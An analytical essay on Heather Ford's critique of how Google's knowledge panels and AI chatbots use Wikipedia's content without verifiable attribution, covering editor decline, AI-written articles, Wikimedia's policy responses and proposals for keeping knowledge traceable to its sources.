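So far there is little sign that the articles are getting worse. Henner, who considers Wikipedia's situation an emergency, writes that the encyclopedia "has never been better". Edits rose by 37 percent between 2016 and 2025, and the number of featured articles, which editors have judged to be the best, also grew. He worries that a shrinking group is doing more of the work, and notes that edits per new user have more than doubled. But this is weak evidence, because the figure divides all edits by new registrations, so it rises whenever registrations fall, even if the work is spread among as many people as before. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2026) took the opposite view, that there are still plenty of people to write the encyclopedia.

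If articles did decline, Google would probably suffer too. In their first experiment, McMahon and colleagues also removed the ordinary links to Wikipedia from some results pages. Participants clicked on a result in 26.1 percent of searches when Wikipedia's links were present and in 14 percent when they were missing. The difference was less certain once the researchers allowed for differences between participants, and removing Wikipedia is a much more drastic change than letting its articles age. Still, the result suggests that Google has an interest in Wikipedia having enough editors. McMahon and colleagues proposed that Google put edit and donation buttons in its knowledge panels, so that people could contribute without first clicking through to an article.

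## Why Ford sees chatbots as the next step

Ford extended her argument to chatbots in an October 2023 talk at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, "Is the Web Eating Itself?" The main record of the talk is a blog post her host, Zuckerman, wrote the same day, so some of the phrasing may be his.

Ford described three ways of looking things up. Search engines used to offer a list of pages, and people chose which ones to open and believe. From 2012, the Knowledge Graph let Google put a single answer on the results page, in its own "voice". ChatGPT then gave answers without a list of pages. Ford saw the Knowledge Graph as the critical moment because it changed what people expected from Google, and she saw ChatGPT as another profound shift.

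### What carries over and what is new

Much of Ford's complaint about chatbots repeats her earlier one about knowledge panels. The user gets one confident answer and can't see its sources, though unpaid contributors did much of the work behind it. AI companies rely on Wikipedia and on sites such as Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange, where people answer each other's questions. Ford thinks the answers are persuasive partly because people have lost trust in institutions, while an automated process seems politically neutral. Her research on the Egyptian article suggests that it isn't, since editors had fought over the wording long before any machine processed it.

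Ford returned to this sequence in *Uniting and reigniting critical Wikimedia research* (Jankowski, Ford and colleagues, 2025), a commentary written with three other media scholars. They write that Google and other corporations built knowledge graphs from Wikimedia's data "without attribution". They call AI companies' use of the data "even more alarming" because it cuts the data's connection to the volunteers who produced it. The claim about knowledge graphs is too sweeping. In her 2023 talk, Ford acknowledged that Google cited Wikimedia on its panels, and criticized voice assistants instead, most of which gave little or no credit.

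Chatbots produce answers in a new way. A knowledge graph retrieves a stored statement and can keep a reference with it. A language model, by contrast, learns by predicting the next chunk of text in an enormous number of documents. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. The trained model consists of those numbers and does not include the documents. It answers a question by generating a likely reply one chunk at a time. It may well give the right population for Johannesburg, but it has no entry for that fact to which a source could be attached.

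Google's missing citations were a design choice, since the Knowledge Graph could have stored its sources and the panels could have displayed them. A model that answers from its training alone has no sources to display. This supports Ford's view that chatbots are worse for verifiability, but it also means that they do more than continue what Google did with its panels.

Her example was Brian Hood, the mayor of a small city near Melbourne. ChatGPT repeatedly described him as having committed financial fraud, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed it. At the time of the talk he was considering suing OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, for defamation. Ford used the case to show how AI systems strip away the details of their sources. A model could make this mistake even if every report it had learned from was accurate, because Hood's name would appear in those reports close to descriptions of the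 crime. In a knowledge graph the same error would be a wrong label between two names, which someone with access could change, but ChatGPT has no such label to change and no article for Hood to edit.

### Four dangers for Wikipedia

In the talk, Ford described several possible disasters for Wikipedia. In the first, contributors use chatbots to fill it with inaccurate articles, and other volunteers must spend their time checking them. She had told Slate in January 2023 that editors might find it "more difficult to patrol content added to the site". For the same Slate article, a Wikipedian named Lih had ChatGPT draft an entry on "weaponized incompetence". He thought the overview was decent, but it cited articles from Forbes, the Guardian and Psychology Today that had never existed.

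AI-written text did reach Wikipedia. Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024), in *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, ran two AI detectors on recently created articles. They set the detectors to flag only 1 percent of articles written before GPT-3.5, an early version of the model behind ChatGPT. The detectors flagged more than 5 percent of new English articles, so false alarms can explain only a small part of these flags. The flagged articles were typically of lower quality, and many were self-promotional or took sides in a controversy. The title of Ford's talk refers to a possible consequence that researchers call model collapse, in which models could get worse with each generation because they learn from a Wikipedia that models have partly written.

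Another danger is that people will use chatbots instead of Wikipedia. The measurements for Wikipedia are mixed, but *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites several studies which found that Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received far fewer questions after ChatGPT's release. Stack Overflow may be a poor guide to Wikipedia, though, because a programmer who gets a working answer from a chatbot has no reason to post the question.

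Ford also expected language models to help English Wikipedia more than editions in smaller languages, making English still more dominant. Small editions have few people to check what a model writes. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* cites a study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that newcomers often had to make important editorial judgments before they had learned how, while experienced editors could rely on their knowledge of Wikipedia's norms. An edition with only a handful of regular editors has little of that knowledge. The paper itself is about WikiVault, a language-model tool that reshaped Korean Wikipedia, so the benefits have not gone to English alone. But Korean has tens of millions of speakers, and its case may not tell us much about languages that the models handle badly.

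The last danger is machine translation, which Ford thinks could become a force for cultural imperialism. She remembered Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, visiting South Africa and asking people to write articles in all 11 official languages. Translating the English articles would be much quicker, but it would also copy English Wikipedia editors' choices about what deserves an article. If they rejected a subject, as they once did the Kenyan superhero Makmende, it would be missing in Zulu too. Ford's example was the Wikipedia in Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, which had the second-largest number of articles of any edition, almost all produced by automated scripts. The example is imperfect because a bot wrote most of those articles from databases of places and species, without translating anything, but it does show how an edition can grow huge without reflecting what its speakers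 care about.

### What Wikipedia's volunteers feared and hoped

Ford had recently heard many of these worries from Wikipedians. From July 2023 to October 2024 she worked with Michael Davis and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu on a study of whether Wikipedia's policies could withstand generative AI. According to the University of Technology Sydney, they gathered the views of Wikimedia practitioners and AI experts, reviewed the literature and analysed Wikipedia's existing rules for vetting automated tools. They wanted to identify where those policies most needed expanding. The Wikimedia Research Fund paid for the work.

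In August 2023 Ford and Davis went to Singapore for Wikimania, the annual conference of Wikimedia's volunteers. Davis reported in a UTS newsletter (2023) that many worried most that the public would gradually rely less on Wikipedia and editors would lose the will to maintain it. Zuckerman relays Ford's impression that Wikimedians were generally optimistic. Some hoped that chatbots would help non-native speakers write good English, or that Wikipedia could build its own, better language model with information that readers could verify. Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation pointed out that they had used machine learning since 2017, and some people saw AI companies as possible customers. Others feared that their work would become "mere fodder" for AI, and that a volunteer site would never look as good as Silicon Valley's products.

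The two accounts are compatible, since someone can like the tools and still fear for Wikipedia. But as Davis noted, people who travel to Singapore for a Wikipedia conference are unusually devoted to it. They may be the last to leave, so their views may be a poor guide to whether casual editors will.

Tim Koskie, who assisted with the research, described a more practical problem in UTS's *Chasing the AI ball over the wall*. Chatbot text sounded so confident that editors had trouble spotting its small mistakes, and volunteers found it discouraging to clean up text that nobody had written in good faith. The tools also changed faster than the researchers could study them. Wikipedians were still telling each other to look for extra fingers in AI pictures when newer programs had begun to draw hands properly.

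Bjork-James (2026) reports in *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* that when Ford presented the research in late 2025, she grouped the community's concerns under reliability, equality, exploitation, sustainability and verifiability. Her explanation of verifiability was close to what she and Graham had written in 2016.

English Wikipedia's editors have since written stricter rules. By January 2026 they had a guideline against generating new articles from scratch with a language model, and they could delete an article without discussion if it contained invented references or a chatbot's remarks to its user. In March 2026 they banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, as Data Phoenix's *Wikipedia bans LLM usage for article rewriting and generation* reports. But AI can also help check articles. Bjork-James describes how the editor Tilman Bayer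 asked GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, to look for mistakes in each day's featured article. In a month it suggested 56, and Bayer confirmed 38 of them, even though featured articles are Wikipedia's best.

### The campaign for verifiability

Ford wants to extend the campaign she called for in 2020 to include AI. She asks designers to develop forms of attribution that work without a page of results, so that someone who hears or reads a chatbot's answer can trace it to a source and challenge it. She also wants systems to flag information that nobody can verify and steer users away from it. Finally, she calls for research into how verifiability affects the survival of projects like Wikipedia, a connection that still needs evidence.

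Ford complained that AI companies learn nothing from open licences except that the material is free to take. She would like a licence to signal that a work is public knowledge and that anyone who reuses it should keep it verifiable. Such a signal might influence a company that wanted to behave well, but copyright would seldom help enforce it, because a model usually puts the facts into new words.

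She also criticized Wikimedia. Wikipedia's own ChatGPT plugin, one of the Foundation's chatbot experiments, did not provide citations, and Wikimedia Enterprise gave its paying customers too little guidance on citing Wikimedia's content.

Enterprise has since become Wikimedia's main way of dealing with AI companies. In January 2026 the Foundation announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity, according to Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia positions itself as a defence against AI slop* (2026). Payment helps with a problem Davis described in UTS (2025): AI companies' programs copy so many pages that they strain Wikipedia's servers. But payment alone does little for verifiability, as Ford said about donations, so much depends on whether the contracts also require attribution. In November 2025 the Foundation urged AI developers to credit Wikipedia's contributors and to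 get its content through Enterprise.

Wikimedia Deutschland, the German Wikimedia association, has tried to make Wikidata more useful to AI. *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) describes the association's Embedding Project, which since 2024 has helped developers use Wikidata to build what it considers more ethical AI models. A chatbot that looks up facts in Wikidata can at least point to an entry that anyone can inspect, but it will also inherit Wikidata's missing references.

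Brent Hecht, one of McMahon's co-authors on the 2017 experiments, favours a tougher approach. In a 2024 talk that Bjork-James summarises, he argued that Wikimedia should use its power to withhold content as leverage in negotiations with AI companies. Withholding content would be awkward for a project that exists to give it away, and Wikimedia couldn't take back the copies that companies already have.

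The most ambitious proposals come from Open Future, a European think tank, and Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia association, which held a roundtable on AI. The roundtable's report, Open Future's *Collective intelligence vs artificial intelligence* (2026), treats Wikimedia as public knowledge infrastructure. Ford likewise told the University of Technology Sydney in 2025 that Wikipedia had become "absolutely critical public knowledge infrastructure". Open Future's white paper *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (2026), which followed in July, warns that Wikimedia could become a "dark commons", which companies use everywhere while the public forgets it exists. To prevent this, it proposes that Wikimedia help set the rules for AI's use of shared knowledge, support alternatives that share its values, and work towards publicly run AI.

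Ford and Open Future both worry that Wikipedia will become a dark commons if every reuse drops its name, but they propose different remedies. Ford focuses on what readers can see and do when an answer appears, and a company could provide much of that by redesigning its product. Open Future wants Wikimedia to gain influence over the whole system, which would take far longer but depend less on the goodwill of companies like Google.

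### Whether a link is enough

In early 2023 ChatGPT typically gave no references, and invented them when asked. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. A program turns the user's question into a search, fetches some pages and adds their text to the model's input, and the model writes a reply with links to the pages. Google's AI Overviews also include links. These models still predict text, as Ford said, but their input now includes sources that the reader can open, which is more than Google offered in 2016 for the population of Oxford.

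With chatbots, as with panels, a link to the right Wikipedia article could restore much of what Ford wants. A chatbot that fetches the current article can use a reader's correction in its next answer, whereas Google's panel for Oxford apparently relied on an old copy. Chatbots may also handle disputed facts better than panels. A reply about Jerusalem can set out both sides' claims, which did not fit in the single line of Google's panel, and the user can ask who disagrees and why.

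But the page a chatbot links to may not support the claim. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, examined articles from its own programmes that a detector had flagged as AI-written. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that most cited real sources that did not support the text. These errors are harder to catch than the imaginary articles in Lih's draft, because the link works and the source is on the right subject. The finding concerns Wikipedia articles, and chatbots that search may make this mistake less often, but a reader can still discover it only by checking the claim against the source.

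Few readers will follow a chatbot's links to its sources. Wikimedia Deutschland reports that chatbots often cite Wikipedia, but that people click on sources about half as often when Google shows them an AI Overview. On Sen's approach, people may still have the right to verify even if few of them use it. But a prominent link that hardly anyone follows could satisfy much of Ford's demand for verifiability and still leave Wikipedia short of volunteers.

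Google now also uses AI to write some of the text in its knowledge panels, combining the last two stages of Ford's sequence. Wikipedia's licence requires credit for a copied paragraph but generally not for a new summary of the facts, so Google can now choose whether to credit Wikipedia in the part of the panel where that credit was most secure. Ford also demands to know how companies choose their facts, but a chatbot's links show readers only which pages it cited, not why it used those pages rather than others.
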